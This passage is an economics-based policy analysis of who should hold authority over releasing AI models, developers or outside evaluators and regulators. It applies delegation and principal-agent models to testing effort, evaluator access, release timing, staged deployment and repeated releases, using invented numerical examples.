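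### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, a board of directors has the formal authority to reject any plan the chief executive proposes. But if the directors know much less than she does and mostly share her aims, they will approve nearly everything, so she has the real authority.

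In their model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until someone investigates, and some would be disastrous. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability by working harder. The principal and the agent have different favourite projects. The agent gets *b* from his own favourite but only a fraction β of *b* from the principal's.

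If the principal has formal authority, she chooses her favourite whenever her research succeeds and accepts the agent's proposal only when it fails, so the agent gains (1 − *E*)*b* from learning the payoffs. If the agent has formal authority, he acts on whatever he finds and follows her suggestion only when he finds nothing, so he gains (1 − β*E*)*b*. This gain is larger, so he works harder, while she works less.

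In a principal-agent example with invented numbers, the developer is the principal and the evaluator is the agent. Each gets a payoff of 0.8 from its own preferred option and 70% of that from the other's, and the research needed to learn the answer with probability *x* reduces its payoff by *x*²/2. When the evaluator only reports and the developer decides, the developer learns the answer 64% of the time and the evaluator 29%. When the evaluator decides, the developer learns it 29% of the time and the evaluator 64%, and the developer's payoff after subtracting its research effort rises from 0.366 to 0.399.

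The developer gains from giving the evaluator the decision only because it then does less research. Its payoff before subtracting research effort falls from 0.569 to 0.441, and the chance that at least one of them learns the answer is 74% whoever decides. Evaluator control may therefore replace the developer's testing instead of adding to it, which would leave the public worse off if the developer's staff can test the model more thoroughly than outsiders can. If each party gets only 50% of its best payoff from the other's preferred option, the developer does better to keep the decision (0.343 against 0.310).

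A change in formal control can also leave real authority unchanged. Hidir and Migrow (2019), in *Credibility, efficiency and the structure of authority*, study two parties who both investigate and who disagree only when they don't know the facts. Suppose the evaluator controls release, and a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The evaluator gets 0.7 from correctly holding back a dangerous model and 0.3 from correctly releasing a safe one. The developer's values are reversed. The developer recommends holding back if it finds danger and otherwise recommends release, even if it has found no evidence either way.

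An evaluator whose own tests were inconclusive will follow a developer's recommendation to release if the developer's tests give a clear answer at least 57% of the time. In Hidir and Migrow's model, a principal who is good at research benefits from giving control to an agent who behaves this way. The agent works harder than he would without control because he knows the principal's recommendation may not be based on evidence, but he still follows it when his own research fails. A developer with many more testers than the evaluator could probably keep real authority over releases in the same way.

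### An evaluator that can block without testing

Authority doesn't raise effort if its holder can do well without learning anything. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that everyone already knows is good for the agent and bad for the principal. A veto gives a cautious evaluator a similar option, since the evaluator can always block the release. Suppose that in the first example, blocking an untested model is worth 0.6 to the evaluator. If the evaluator controls release, it then gains only 0.2 from learning the answer and does so 20% of the time, compared with 29% when it only reports. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling out the project in advance or letting the principal veto it. For AI, the equivalent might be a rule that the evaluator must present evidence of danger to block a model.

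In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2024) derive the best limits on an agent's decisions when learning takes him effort. If his bias is small, the principal should ban the decision he would make without learning anything, ban the decisions near it, and cap the high ones. The gap this leaves in his options would hurt both parties if he already knew everything, but when he doesn't, it makes staying uninformed worse for him.

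On the same scale of restrictions from 0 to 1, an evaluator with a bias of 0.1 sets a restriction of 0.6 if it learns nothing. Learning the right answer would reduce its expected loss by 0.083. If the developer bans every restriction between 0.4 and 0.8, learning the right answer would reduce the evaluator's expected loss by 0.118, even though it would sometimes learn that it wants a banned restriction.

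Because the evaluator is biased, this ban does the developer little harm. An ignorant evaluator is now indifferent between 0.4 and 0.8. If it picks 0.4, it is 0.1 away from 0.5, the developer's own choice in ignorance, just as it was at 0.6 before the ban. An unbiased evaluator would have picked 0.5 without the ban, so any gap around 0.5 would move it away from the developer's choice. Ball and Gao find that, for a range of research costs, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

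Disagreement about the facts can increase testing too. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) begins with a choice between two policies, where the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An agent who is already 90% sure which is right gains at most 0.1 from finding out, while an agent who is evenly split gains 0.5. In the fuller version, the agent also chooses what to investigate, and his prior opinion slants that choice. The principal then does best with an agent who leans the same way as she does but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues find that she should pick the same agent whether he decides or only recommends. For AI, this counts against choosing an evaluator who is already convinced that a model is dangerous or harmless, whether the evaluator decides on release or only advises.

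### When a report gets as much testing as control

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the expert learns either everything or nothing. If the expert can instead choose how much to learn, or what to learn about, having the expert report to a separate decision-maker often works better than letting the expert decide.

In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) lets the sender choose how finely to investigate, and assumes that a less detailed investigation always takes fewer resources. Because gathering detail and then withholding it would waste resources, the sender learns only what it is willing to report, and reports all of it. Pei also finds that a sender biased towards larger actions can be more precise when recommending them. A cautious evaluator that chooses how finely to test can therefore be more precise in its alarming reports than in its reassuring ones, whereas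 in the cheap-talk model with a fully informed evaluator, the alarming reports were vaguer.

In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) model research as a series of trials, each paid for by the evaluator. Each trial succeeds with probability θ, which is also the level of restriction that is best for the developer. Suppose the evaluator's bias is 0.01 and a trial costs 1/600. If the evaluator controls the decision, it stops after eight trials because a ninth would cost more than it is worth, and the developer's expected loss is 0.017.

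If the evaluator only reports, the developer can ignore any report based on fewer than 40 trials. Running 40 trials adds 0.067 to the evaluator's loss, but being ignored would add 0.079, so it runs them. Its bias is so small that it also reports the results truthfully, because exaggerating by even one success would move the restriction further than it wants. The developer's loss falls to 0.004.

This result requires a small bias and an evaluator that pays for its own trials and cares about the outcome. It works best when the developer can see how many trials the evaluator ran. If the developer can't, Argenziano and colleagues still find extra effort, but under stricter conditions. The developer's threat to ignore an evaluator that ran too few trials must also be believable. Argenziano and colleagues point to American courts, where a judge can exclude an expert whose testimony lacks sufficient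 facts. The threat is much weaker in AI, because a developer would look reckless if it ignored signs of danger on the grounds that the evaluator had run 30 trials instead of 40.

Evaluators also choose what to study. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) models an expert and a decision maker whose ideal decisions are different but related. The expert can learn about either one. If he controls the decision, he learns only about his own ideal. If he has to report to the decision maker instead, the decision maker will discount advice based on such one-sided research. In a class of problems the paper identifies, the expert responds by gathering information that is equally useful to both, and reporting is better than delegating the decision to him.

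Their earlier paper, *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (2015), reaches a different result when a third party directs the research. For example, a car company's American division studies customers in two markets and advises the European division, which chooses the design. Headquarters makes the study concentrate more on European customers, so the European division can take the advice at face value, and it makes no difference which division decides. The model assumes that neither division pays for the information and that no one expects a conflict beforehand. The second assumption does not hold for an evaluator known for its caution.

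Using several evaluators introduces a further trade-off. Fehrler compared experts who advise individually with experts who decide as a group, both in theory and in the laboratory. The individual advisers acquired at least as much information as the groups, but the groups were better at combining the information they had.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal does her own research and, when it succeeds, overrules the agent, which wastes his work. In these models of reporting, by contrast, the decision maker depends on the expert's research. Developers have their own testers, so Aghion and Tirole's warning applies most where the developer's tests overlap with the evaluator's. Where only the evaluator can run a test, it may well put in as much effort if it only reports the results as it would if it controlled the release.

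### Paying for evidence bit by bit

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models research as a gradual process that someone can stop at any time. An "informer" pays for the research, and an "evaluator" uses it to approve or reject a project. The evaluator runs no tests, so "approver" is a clearer name.

The project is either good or bad, and both parties start with the same estimate of the chance that it is good. Research costs the informer money for as long as it continues, and everyone sees the results. If the project is approved, the informer gets the same benefit whether it is good or bad, while the approver gains if it is good and loses if it is bad. Both get nothing from rejection.

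Henry and Ottaviani take their benchmark from Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied a statistician who both pays for the evidence and makes the decision. She sets a lower and an upper standard for the probability that the project is good, and continues the research until the probability reaches one of them. She rejects the project at the lower standard and approves it at the upper one. The socially best outcome is the one she would choose if she counted both parties' payoffs, including the cost of research.

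Once two parties split these tasks, the informer controls the lower standard, since no one can make it continue. The upper standard depends on the organisation:

- Under informer authority, the informer can ask for approval once, and the approver must accept or reject for good. The informer stops as soon as the approver is just willing to accept.
- Under no commitment, the approver can keep asking for more research. It pays nothing for the results, so it asks for more than it needs to break even.
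- Under approver commitment, the approver announces its standard before research begins and keeps to it. It chooses a lower standard than it would demand without commitment, so that the informer doesn't give up too early.

Suppose the project starts with a 50% chance of being good. The informer gains 1 from approval. The approver gains 1 if the approved project is good and loses 4 if it is bad, so it breaks even when the chance of a good project is 80%. Delay does not reduce these payoffs. Research that would typically raise the estimate for a good project from 50% to about 73% costs 0.1 when research is cheap and 0.4 when it is expensive. Research stops when the estimated chance that the project is good reaches a percentage shown in the table.

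| Arrangement | Cheap research: reject / approve at | Total payoff | Expensive research: reject / approve at | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's social benchmark | 7% / 96% | 0.61 | 28% / 84% | 0.19 |
| Informer authority | 8% / 80% | 0.45 | 28% / 80% | 0.19 |
| Approver commitment | 16% / 99% | 0.55 | 38% / 89% | 0.15 |
| Approver pays and decides | 17% / 97% | 0.57 | rejects without research | 0 |

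The last row is Wald's problem for an approver that counts only its own payoff, and it is not one of Henry and Ottaviani's three organisations. The table omits the no-commitment case because, when delay doesn't reduce payoffs, the approver always prefers to wait for one more result. An informer that expects this never starts testing, so both parties get nothing. Henry and Ottaviani prove that, in general, both sides do better with commitment than without it.

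When research is cheap, informer authority, in which the party doing the research also decides on approval, lets through too many bad projects. One approved project in five is bad, compared with about one in a hundred under a committed approver, who sets the approval standard in advance. When research is expensive, the committed approver's standard leads the informer to give up while the project still has a 38% chance of being good, whereas informer authority comes very close to the social benchmark.

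The reversal has two causes. First, when research is costly, the informer gives up too early in all three organisations because it ignores what the approver would gain from learning more. A higher approval standard makes it give up even earlier. Second, the approver ignores the cost of research and the informer's benefit from approval. As research gets more expensive, the socially optimal standard of evidence falls, but the approver never goes below its own break-even point. Henry and Ottaviani show that informer authority is socially better above a certain research cost, and at any research cost if the losses from delay are large enough.

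### The developer as informer

In the most direct application to AI, the developer is the informer, because it pays for safety tests and wants permission to release, and an outside body with a veto is the approver. If that body also runs tests, it is partly an informer too, and the model fits less well.

Under informer authority in Henry and Ottaviani's model, the approver can still refuse, whereas in AI today the developer decides. Henry and Ottaviani compare informer authority to the early American drug market, where companies presented evidence and doctors and patients decided whether to use the drug. Customers are the closest equivalent for AI, but they don't bear most of the harm that an AI model could do to other people, so they would accept more risk than the public would. The paper's case for informer authority therefore gives little support to leaving release to developers and their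 customers.

The advantage of commitment applies well to AI release decisions. An evaluator with an open-ended right to demand more tests could discourage testing, and both sides would do better with a standard fixed in advance. That standard can also be stricter than is best for everyone involved, but this depends on the cost of testing relative to the stakes. In the model, multiplying every benefit and harm by ten has the same effect as dividing the cost of research by ten. A committed approver therefore does better in the model than informer authority when a release could cause very great harm and delay would do little.

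The approver could also be a government agency that counts the developer's costs and benefits along with everyone else's. Henry and Ottaviani find that such an agency should sometimes set a standard high enough to prevent research on an unpromising project.

The model's treatment of an informer who gives up fits AI less well. A drug company may abandon a drug after bad results, but an AI developer can retrain its system, add safeguards or offer it to fewer customers, and then apply again. A strict standard may therefore make a system safer instead of keeping it off the market, so the loss from strictness would be smaller than the table shows.

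### The outside evaluator as informer

Under reporting, the evaluator can be treated as the informer and the developer as the approver. The informer in the model always wants approval, so if the evaluator is cautious, the "project" to be approved is again holding the AI model back. The evaluator spends resources looking for evidence of danger, and the developer holds the AI model back if that evidence is strong enough.

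Under informer authority, the evaluator would stop testing once it had enough evidence to persuade the developer. If the developer keeps asking for more proof, the evaluator may decide not to test at all. A developer that wants warnings should therefore announce in advance what evidence would make it hold a model back. A safety framework can do this if evaluators believe the developer will follow it.

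The claim that informer authority is socially optimal doesn't hold under this second mapping, because the total payoff counts only the evaluator and the developer. It includes the public's losses only to the extent that one of them feels those losses. Real evaluators also care whether a model is dangerous, and someone usually pays them, which further changes their incentives.

An evaluator that controls release and runs its own tests is closer to the last row of the table. When research is cheap, this evaluator leaves the two parties together slightly better off than a committed approver that relies on the informer's tests. When research is expensive, it rejects the project without testing it. If a government gave evaluators control without paying for their tests, they might reject AI systems untested.

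### Selective testing and access to the model

Henry and Ottaviani assume in their model that the informer and the approver both see all the results. They note that the outcome would be the same if the informer saw the results privately and could prove them to the approver, but only if the approver knew how long the research had lasted. Otherwise, the informer could run many tests and show only the best one.

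Suppose a test clears a safe model 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time, and the model is equally likely to be either. One clean result raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 82%. If the developer ran the test five times and showed only a clean result, the probability is 60%, because a dangerous model would pass at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. An approver who doesn't know about the other four tests will be too confident that the model is safe. Giving the approver a veto doesn't solve this unless the approver learns how many tests the developer ran.

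When an outside evaluator does the testing, the developer can influence the results by limiting access. It may give the evaluator an early checkpoint, only a few days, or a version that refuses dangerous requests when the evaluator needs to see what the model can do without safeguards. These limits mean each piece of evidence takes more effort to gather. The rows for informer authority show the effect when the evaluator is the informer and is looking for danger. When research takes little effort, the evaluator stops testing once the chance that the model should be held back has fallen to 8%. When research takes four times as much effort, it stops at 28%, and the developer then releases the model. Limiting access can therefore reduce the number of warnings the developer gets, even if it never overrules any.

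Whether evaluator control would improve access is less clear. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent whose information would make the principal's own research easier. Here the developer is the agent and the evaluator is the principal. If the developer has formal authority, it always gains from sharing the information, because it can use the evaluator's suggestion when its own research fails. If the evaluator has formal authority, the developer shares only if β, the fraction of its best payoff it would get from the evaluator's favourite launch plan, is greater than *e*, the probability that it knows its own favourite plan. If β is 60% and *e* is 90%, for example, the developer doesn't share. By this argument, evaluators would get better access if they gave up control.

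But in that model an uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, so the developer benefits from the evaluator's ignorance. If the evaluator instead blocks models it can't assess, the developer can benefit from giving it more access. Suppose the release thresholds are again 5% for the developer and 2% for the evaluator, and both put the probability of serious harm at 3% before testing. The evaluator's test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time with full access and 30% of the time with restricted access, and it never flags a safe one. With full access, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.6%, so the evaluator approves the release. With restricted access, a clean result lowers it only to 2.1%, so the evaluator blocks the release.

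Giving an evaluator control over release can improve its access if it is willing to block a model it couldn't test properly. A developer that expects a clean result then has a strong reason to give full access. If the evaluator only reports its findings, the same developer would release the model after a clean result whether or not it had given full access. It may still want to give full access to find out about a danger, but it also risks the publication of a finding it would rather have kept private. If an evaluator with control over release approves models it couldn't test properly, the developer has a reason to restrict access.

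## Deciding when to release, and deciding repeatedly

More testing usually delays the launch. A developer that holds a model back this month can still release it next month, so it is often deciding when to release rather than whether to. The value of waiting depends on what the developer would learn and whether it could undo the release.

A developer that gains 1 from a safe release and loses 19 from a harmful one has the 5% release threshold from the earlier example. If its model has a 3% probability of causing serious harm and it must publish the weights today or never, publishing is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40 on average, so it publishes. If it can instead wait three months, losing a tenth of the benefit but learning whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.87 on average. With that option, the developer should publish today only if the probability of harm is below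 about 0.5%.

The answer changes if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Suppose the developer would notice a serious problem and withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm had occurred. Launching today is then worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 1.9 = 0.91, slightly more than waiting, and the threshold for launching today returns to 5%. So it can be right to offer a model through an app while holding back its weights, even if the developer estimates the same risk for both.

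In this example the developer learns the truth by waiting. If it has to learn it from an evaluator with different preferences, the evaluator may slant its advice about when to release. Applying the economic models of this problem to AI is again an inference.

### An adviser who wants to wait

*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a principal who must choose when to take an irreversible step, such as an oil company deciding when to drill. Everyone can see the oil price *X*, but only the regional manager knows θ, the amount of oil in the well. Drilling costs *I* and brings in θ*X*.

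Even without any disagreement, the company should wait to drill until θ*X* reaches *I* × β/(β − 1), not just *I*, because the price might fall afterwards and the company can't get its money back. Here β depends on the discount rate and on how fast and how unpredictably the price moves. With the numbers behind one of the paper's graphs, the company should wait until the oil is worth about 1.9 times the cost of drilling.

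The manager gets an extra payoff *b* when drilling starts. If *b* is positive, he wants to drill earlier than head office does, and if it is negative, he wants to drill later. Head office can't pay him for good advice and can't commit to following it.

The appendix to the paper removes the price from the problem, leaving only the choice of a date. In a version rescaled to an AI launch, the evaluator is the adviser, and the developer's best date, θ, is equally likely to be any time in the eight months after the model is finished. The evaluator knows θ and wants the launch to happen one month after θ. Each side's loss is the square of the number of months between the launch and its preferred date.

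If the evaluator can report only once, at the start, this is the cheap-talk problem again. It can credibly say only whether θ falls in the first two months or the last six, and the developer launches after one month or after five. (The appendix attaches these ranges to the wrong direction of bias, but the expected losses are the same either way.)

If the evaluator can speak at any time, it advises waiting until one month after θ and then advises launching. The developer can then work out that its own best date was a month ago. It can't go back, and more delay would only make things worse, so it launches at once. The evaluator gets the date it wanted by being honest, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

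The developer must also be willing to keep waiting for the advice. After five months of silence, it knows that θ lies between four and eight months, so an immediate launch would probably be too early. After seven months, it knows that θ lies between six and eight. The midpoint is seven, so the developer stops waiting and launches.

| Who decides, and how | Principal's loss if the adviser wants to launch a month later | Principal's loss if the adviser wants to launch a month earlier |
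|---|---|---|
| Principal, without advice | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Principal, after one report at the start | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Principal, with advice throughout | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| Adviser, without limits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adviser, within the best time limit | 0.83 | 0.83 |

When the adviser is cautious, a principal who keeps the decision and listens to the adviser throughout does as well as under the best limited delegation, and better than under full delegation. For a single decision, Dessein found that the principal should hand over control when the bias is small. Grenadier and colleagues' result differs because the developer can't choose a release date that has already passed. A developer deciding how tightly to restrict a model can choose θ as soon as it learns θ, and ignore what the evaluator wanted. It can't do this with a release date, because θ has passed by the time it learns it.

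The evaluator in this example has a great deal of real authority, although the developer has the formal right to decide. Any AI model whose best date falls in the first six months launches exactly when the evaluator wants. In a version of the main theoretical model where θ can be arbitrarily close to zero and the bias isn't extreme, the principal never stops listening, so reporting and evaluator control always lead to the same date.

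### The developer's measure and the public's

By its own measure, then, the developer does better under reporting than under full evaluator control. It loses 0.83 instead of 1.00 because it keeps the right to launch after seven months if the evaluator hasn't reported.

Suppose the developer wants to release too early and the evaluator would choose the same date as the public. Evaluator control then causes the public no loss. Under reporting, the developer launches at seven months in the quarter of cases where the public would have waited up to two months longer, and the public's expected loss is 0.33. The models in these cases have the latest best release dates, so they presumably have the most serious problems.

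Evaluator control can be better for the public than reporting even when the public doesn't fully agree with the evaluator. The evaluator wants to wait a full month, but its control is still better for the public if the public's preferred date is more than about ten days after the developer's. If the gap is smaller, reporting is better.

The loss of 0.33 is still modest compared with the 1.00 the public would lose if the developer knew θ, since it would then launch at θ. Grenadier and colleagues make the related point in their conclusion that when the principal wants to act too early, an unbiased adviser can produce an unbiased decision, even if the principal has formal authority. An impatient developer that depends on a careful evaluator for information may therefore behave quite well.

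This assumes that the developer depends on the evaluator, but real developers test their own models. In an extension of the paper's model, the principal might discover θ on her own at any moment. The agent then speaks up sooner, because staying silent no longer guarantees a delay. The principal gains both from her own discoveries and from the earlier advice. If the developer is the principal and is too eager to release, both effects can hurt the public.

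The result also requires the evaluator to stay involved until the launch. If the contract asks for one final report by a fixed date, the second row of the table applies, and the developer's loss is nearly three times as large. A developer that has already announced a launch date has given up the choice of when to launch, which the evaluator's advice was supposed to inform.

The evaluator in the example knows θ from the start and chooses when to reveal it. A real evaluator that advises waiting may not have finished its tests. That makes its silence harder to interpret, and the developer may lose patience at the wrong time.

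### An adviser who is eager to launch

A regulator that relies on a developer for information has the opposite problem. Suppose the regulator is the principal and θ is now the regulator's best launch date. The developer knows θ but wants to launch a month earlier. If the developer recommended launching on the date it wanted, the regulator would work out θ and make it wait another month. Expecting this, the developer would recommend launching even earlier, and its advice would stop being precise.

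The developer can then credibly say only whether θ falls in the first six months or the last two. Talking throughout the eight months doesn't help, because the regulator can always respond to a recommendation by waiting. Full delegation cuts the regulator's loss from 2.33 to 1.00. The loss falls to 0.83 if the regulator forbids a launch in the first month and lets the developer choose after that. Grenadier and colleagues show that when the agent is eager, delegation with the right starting date always beats keeping control, unless the agent's bias is so large that his information is useless.

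Full delegation is attractive only when the developer's bias is small. If the developer wanted to launch three months too early, full delegation would produce a loss of 9.00. The regulator would do better to ignore the developer and order a launch at four months, for a loss of 5.33. Banning launches for the first three months and then letting the developer choose would reduce the loss to 4.50.

These figures are based on the assumption that launching a month too early is no worse than launching a month too late. That is hard to defend for published weights, because an early release may cause irreversible harm, while a late one mostly postpones benefits. The more the losses from early release exceed those from delay, the weaker the case for trusting an eager developer with the date, and the longer the ban should last.

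Withdrawing a model is also a decision about timing, and a cautious evaluator is likely to want a late launch but an early withdrawal. In an abstract of their 2015 paper, Grenadier and colleagues conclude that head office should always keep the decision to close a plant but may do better to let managers decide when to launch a product, because managers tend to close plants too late and launch products too early. By the same logic, a developer should keep the launch decision and listen to the evaluator, but might gain by letting the evaluator suspend a model already running on the developer's servers.

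### A deadline that moves with the evidence

Some evidence about a model appears only after people start using it, which is one reason to release in stages. Guo's *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (2016) studies how much freedom a principal should give an agent who runs an experiment and wants to continue it for longer than the principal does.

At every moment the agent divides a resource between a safe activity with a known payoff and an experiment that is either good or bad. A good experiment produces successes at random, at an average rate λ, and a bad one never produces any. The agent and the principal both see every success, but only the agent knows his initial estimate of the probability that the experiment is good. He also values successes more, relative to the safe payoff, than the principal does. If they knew whether the experiment was good, they would agree on what to do.

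As time passes without a success, the probability that the experiment is good falls. Each party would stop when it reached

*r*/(*r* + (λ + *r*)η),

where *r* is the discount rate and η is that party's net benefit from a good experiment divided by its cost. The agent's η is higher, so he stops at a lower probability.

In a staged AI release, the agent could be a developer that gives a few hospitals early access to a model, and the principal could be a regulator that permits it. The downside of the experiment is the risk that each month of access carries, and a success is a documented medical benefit. Suppose a good model produces 0.9 successes a month, and both sides discount the future by 10% a month because newer models will replace this one. Suppose also that η is 0.4 for the regulator and 0.9 for the developer. The regulator would then stop the experiment when the probability that the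 model is good fell to 20%, and the developer would stop at 10%. The regulator thinks the developer's initial estimate of this probability is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%.

Guo shows that, under a condition these numbers satisfy, the best rule for the principal is a cutoff, which here is a two-month deadline. The developer can stop earlier, but it must stop at two months unless there has been a success. In this version, one success proves that the model is good, so the experiment continues. If a success only suggests that the model is good, each one pushes the deadline back.

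The rule doesn't constrain a pessimistic developer. If its initial estimate was 30%, it stops on its own after a month and a half, although a regulator that knew the estimate would have stopped it in less than three weeks. A developer that started at 80% has to stop at two months, although a fully informed regulator would have allowed three. In Guo's model, pessimistic developers experiment too much and the most optimistic ones too little. The regulator accepts both errors because it can't tell the two kinds of developer apart until one of them stops.

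This deadline is also unusually easy to keep. When two months have passed, the regulator knows only that the developer started at 40% or higher, which means 60% on average. Two months without a success reduce that 60% to 20%, the point at which the regulator itself would stop, so it has no reason to extend the deadline when it arrives or to shorten it beforehand. Guo calls such a rule time-consistent. This matters in AI because developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, so a limit is more useful if they will still want to enforce it later.

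In Guo's example, confidence falls when there is no news. In a staged AI release, a quiet month is usually reassuring, and the informative event is an accident or an attack. A cutoff would then work better as a minimum level of confidence than as a date. The developer could continue while the evidence kept confidence above the minimum, and would have to stop if an incident pushed it below. Guo proves the result for a broader class of random processes than the one in the example, but applying it to AI incidents would require checking that they follow a process in that class. The developer must also be able to end each stage, which is possible when access is limited to selected hospitals but not after the weights are published.

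The same mathematics applies to an evaluator that wants to keep testing. Here the experiment is the testing, a success is finding a serious fault, and the developer is the principal that pays for the delay. A cutoff would let the evaluator delay a release for a fixed period, with an extension each time it found a serious fault. The evaluator could also stop early if it thought further tests were pointless. This would be evaluator control with a time limit, but a developer that sets the limit by its own costs and benefits will probably make it shorter than the public would.

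### Learning from one decision before making the next

A principal can also learn what an agent knows by letting him make an early decision. In *Delegation and Information Revelation*, Gautier and Paolini consider two decisions that depend on the same unknown fact. The principal can make both after hearing the agent's messages, or she can let the agent make the first, observe his choice, and then make the second herself.

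On the earlier scale of restrictions from 0 to 1, a model needs a restriction of either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability, and the evaluator wants it to be 0.12 tighter than the developer does. If the developer asks which restriction the model needs, the evaluator will always say 0.5, because that is closer than 0.3 to what it wants in both cases. The developer therefore learns nothing, sets 0.4 for both the limited release and the general one, and loses 0.020 in total.

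If the evaluator sets the terms of the limited release, it chooses 0.42 when the model needs 0.3 and 0.62 when the model needs 0.5. It could mislead the developer by choosing 0.62 in the first case, but even the evaluator would consider that limited release far too strict, and the gain in the second decision wouldn't make up for this. The developer can therefore infer what the model needs from the evaluator's choice and set the general release correctly. The developer's total loss is 0.0144, all from the first decision.

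For AI, this suggests letting an evaluator control an early stage of release, such as access for selected customers, and letting the developer control general access. The method works because the evaluator wants to avoid being too strict as well as too lenient. An evaluator that lost nothing by being too strict would always choose 0.62.

### Earning and losing authority over a series of releases

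Developers release many models, so an evaluator's conduct on one can affect how much authority it has over the next. *Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) models such a relationship. In each period, the principal either freezes projects or lets the agent decide whether to adopt one. The agent sees whether the project is good. The principal wants to adopt good projects and reject bad ones, while the agent is more willing to adopt.

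The agent will turn down a bad project only if he gets something in return. The principal has no money to offer, so she rewards him by tolerating some bad projects later. Lipnowski and Ramos show that the best arrangements work like a budget, where restraint earns the agent future projects and adoption uses them up. The budget is limited because the principal can always stop all projects. If 40% of projects give her a gain of 1 and the rest a loss of 1, giving the agent unlimited freedom leaves her with an average loss of 0.2 per period, and she would rather stop. She therefore cannot credibly promise unlimited freedom, and the agent loses autonomy over time.

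The agent in this model could be a developer that wants to release AI models and answers to a regulator. The regulator would then reward the developer for holding back one dangerous model by letting it release another bad one later. That may be tolerable for minor faults, but it makes no sense for catastrophic risks. If the agent is an evaluator and the "projects" are delays, the developer would accept some unjustified delays later in return for the evaluator's restraint now, which is a safer arrangement.

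Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), in *Power dynamics in organizations*, focus on a principal who can't tell whether the agent has let her down. Their model fits an evaluator with control over releases rather well. For each AI model, the developer either decides by itself and chooses a safe routine option, say a narrow launch, that is worth 2 to both sides, or lets the evaluator decide. The evaluator can always hold the AI model back, which is worth 3 to the evaluator and 1 to the developer. Sometimes it can instead approve a wide launch, which is worth 1 to the evaluator and 3 to the developer. A wide launch is possible only if the AI model is safe enough, and only the evaluator knows that. (The numbers are invented.)

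When the evaluator holds a model back, the developer can't tell whether a wide launch was impossible or the evaluator was being overcautious, so it keeps count of how often this happens. In *The Burden of Past Promises*, a preliminary 2014 version of the paper, Li and colleagues show that the principal starts by delegating, on the understanding that the agent will choose her favourite project whenever he can. If he does so often enough, she eventually rewards him with permanent control. If he doesn't, she either takes control back permanently or ends the relationship.

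An honest evaluator can therefore lose its authority through bad luck. If half of all AI models are too dangerous for a wide launch, four in a row will be too dangerous one time in 16, and the evaluator will be right to hold them all back. The agent in Li and colleagues' model can't choose a project that isn't available, but a real evaluator can approve an unsafe AI model, and it has a reason to do so if it sees that it is losing its authority.

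The two papers reach different conclusions about whether earned authority can last because they differ in what the principal can do without the agent. Lipnowski and Ramos's principal can freeze all projects and lose nothing else. In Li and colleagues' model, a principal who takes back promised control loses the agent's cooperation entirely, which would be worse for her than letting him decide. Today a developer can do without any particular outside evaluator fairly easily, so Lipnowski and Ramos's model seems closer to AI. A law requiring independent approval, or customers who insisted on it, would bring AI nearer to Li and colleagues' model.

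Fast-changing models weaken these arrangements because they shorten the period that the developer's promises can cover. In the example, the evaluator loses 2 today by approving a wide launch. Having permanent control rather than none is worth 1 more to the evaluator for each later release. If the arrangement has an 80% chance of surviving from each release to the next, the evaluator can expect four more releases, so the promise is worth up to 4. If the chance is 50%, it can expect only one more, and a promise worth 1 won't persuade it to give up 2. The developer could threaten to end the relationship, which would put 3 per release at stake instead of 1, but it would then lose the evaluator's help as well.

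However, frequent releases also give an evaluator more chances to build a track record. That record can become less relevant as AI systems change, because good judgment about a chatbot's answers is weak evidence of good judgment about an agent that can break into networks.

In Li and colleagues' analysis, a principal who has promised an agent permanent control may be late to adopt a better project that turns up later, or may never adopt it, even if everyone can see the project and she would have adopted it at the start. They cite Sears as an example. *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (Kellogg Insight, 2017) recounts that the company's mail-order catalogue was losing large sums by the early 1990s, after analysts had argued for years against keeping it going. An evaluator that earned permanent control over one generation of AI models could likewise keep that control after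 its methods no longer suited the technology. A right that expires unless renewed would avoid this but would be a smaller reward.

### Competition and the value of waiting

All the arguments for waiting depend on the opportunity to release still being worth something later. In the oil example, the discount rate of 15% a year can be read as 5% interest plus a 10% chance each year that the opportunity disappears. If that chance rises to 50%, the company should drill when the oil is worth about 1.3 times the cost, instead of 1.9 times. A rival about to launch a similar AI model gives a developer the same kind of reason to release sooner.

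In the example at the start of this section, waiting three months reduced the developer's benefit by a tenth. If a rival's launch would reduce that benefit by 60%, the developer should publish the weights immediately, despite the 3% risk. The public loses much less from the delay, since most customers who switch to the rival still get a capable model. Competition therefore shifts the developer's preferred release date earlier by much more than it shifts the public's.

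A developer in a hurry also listens less to the evaluator. Grenadier and colleagues get the same results when the two sides differ only in their impatience, so the evaluator looks more biased to a hurried developer. If the gap in the eight-month example grows from one month to three, the developer stops listening after five months instead of seven. The evaluator's advice then affects the launch date only for the quarter of models whose best date is in the first two months. If the gap reaches four months, the developer ignores the evaluator and launches at four months.

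Two models from 2026 address when to release AI that both attackers and defenders can use. In Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues' *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a developer chooses how long defenders have an AI model before everyone else gets it. Defenders must find a software flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. If everyone gets the AI model on the same day, both sides speed up, but attackers still have fewer steps to complete. If defenders get it first, attackers have only the previous generation until the general release.

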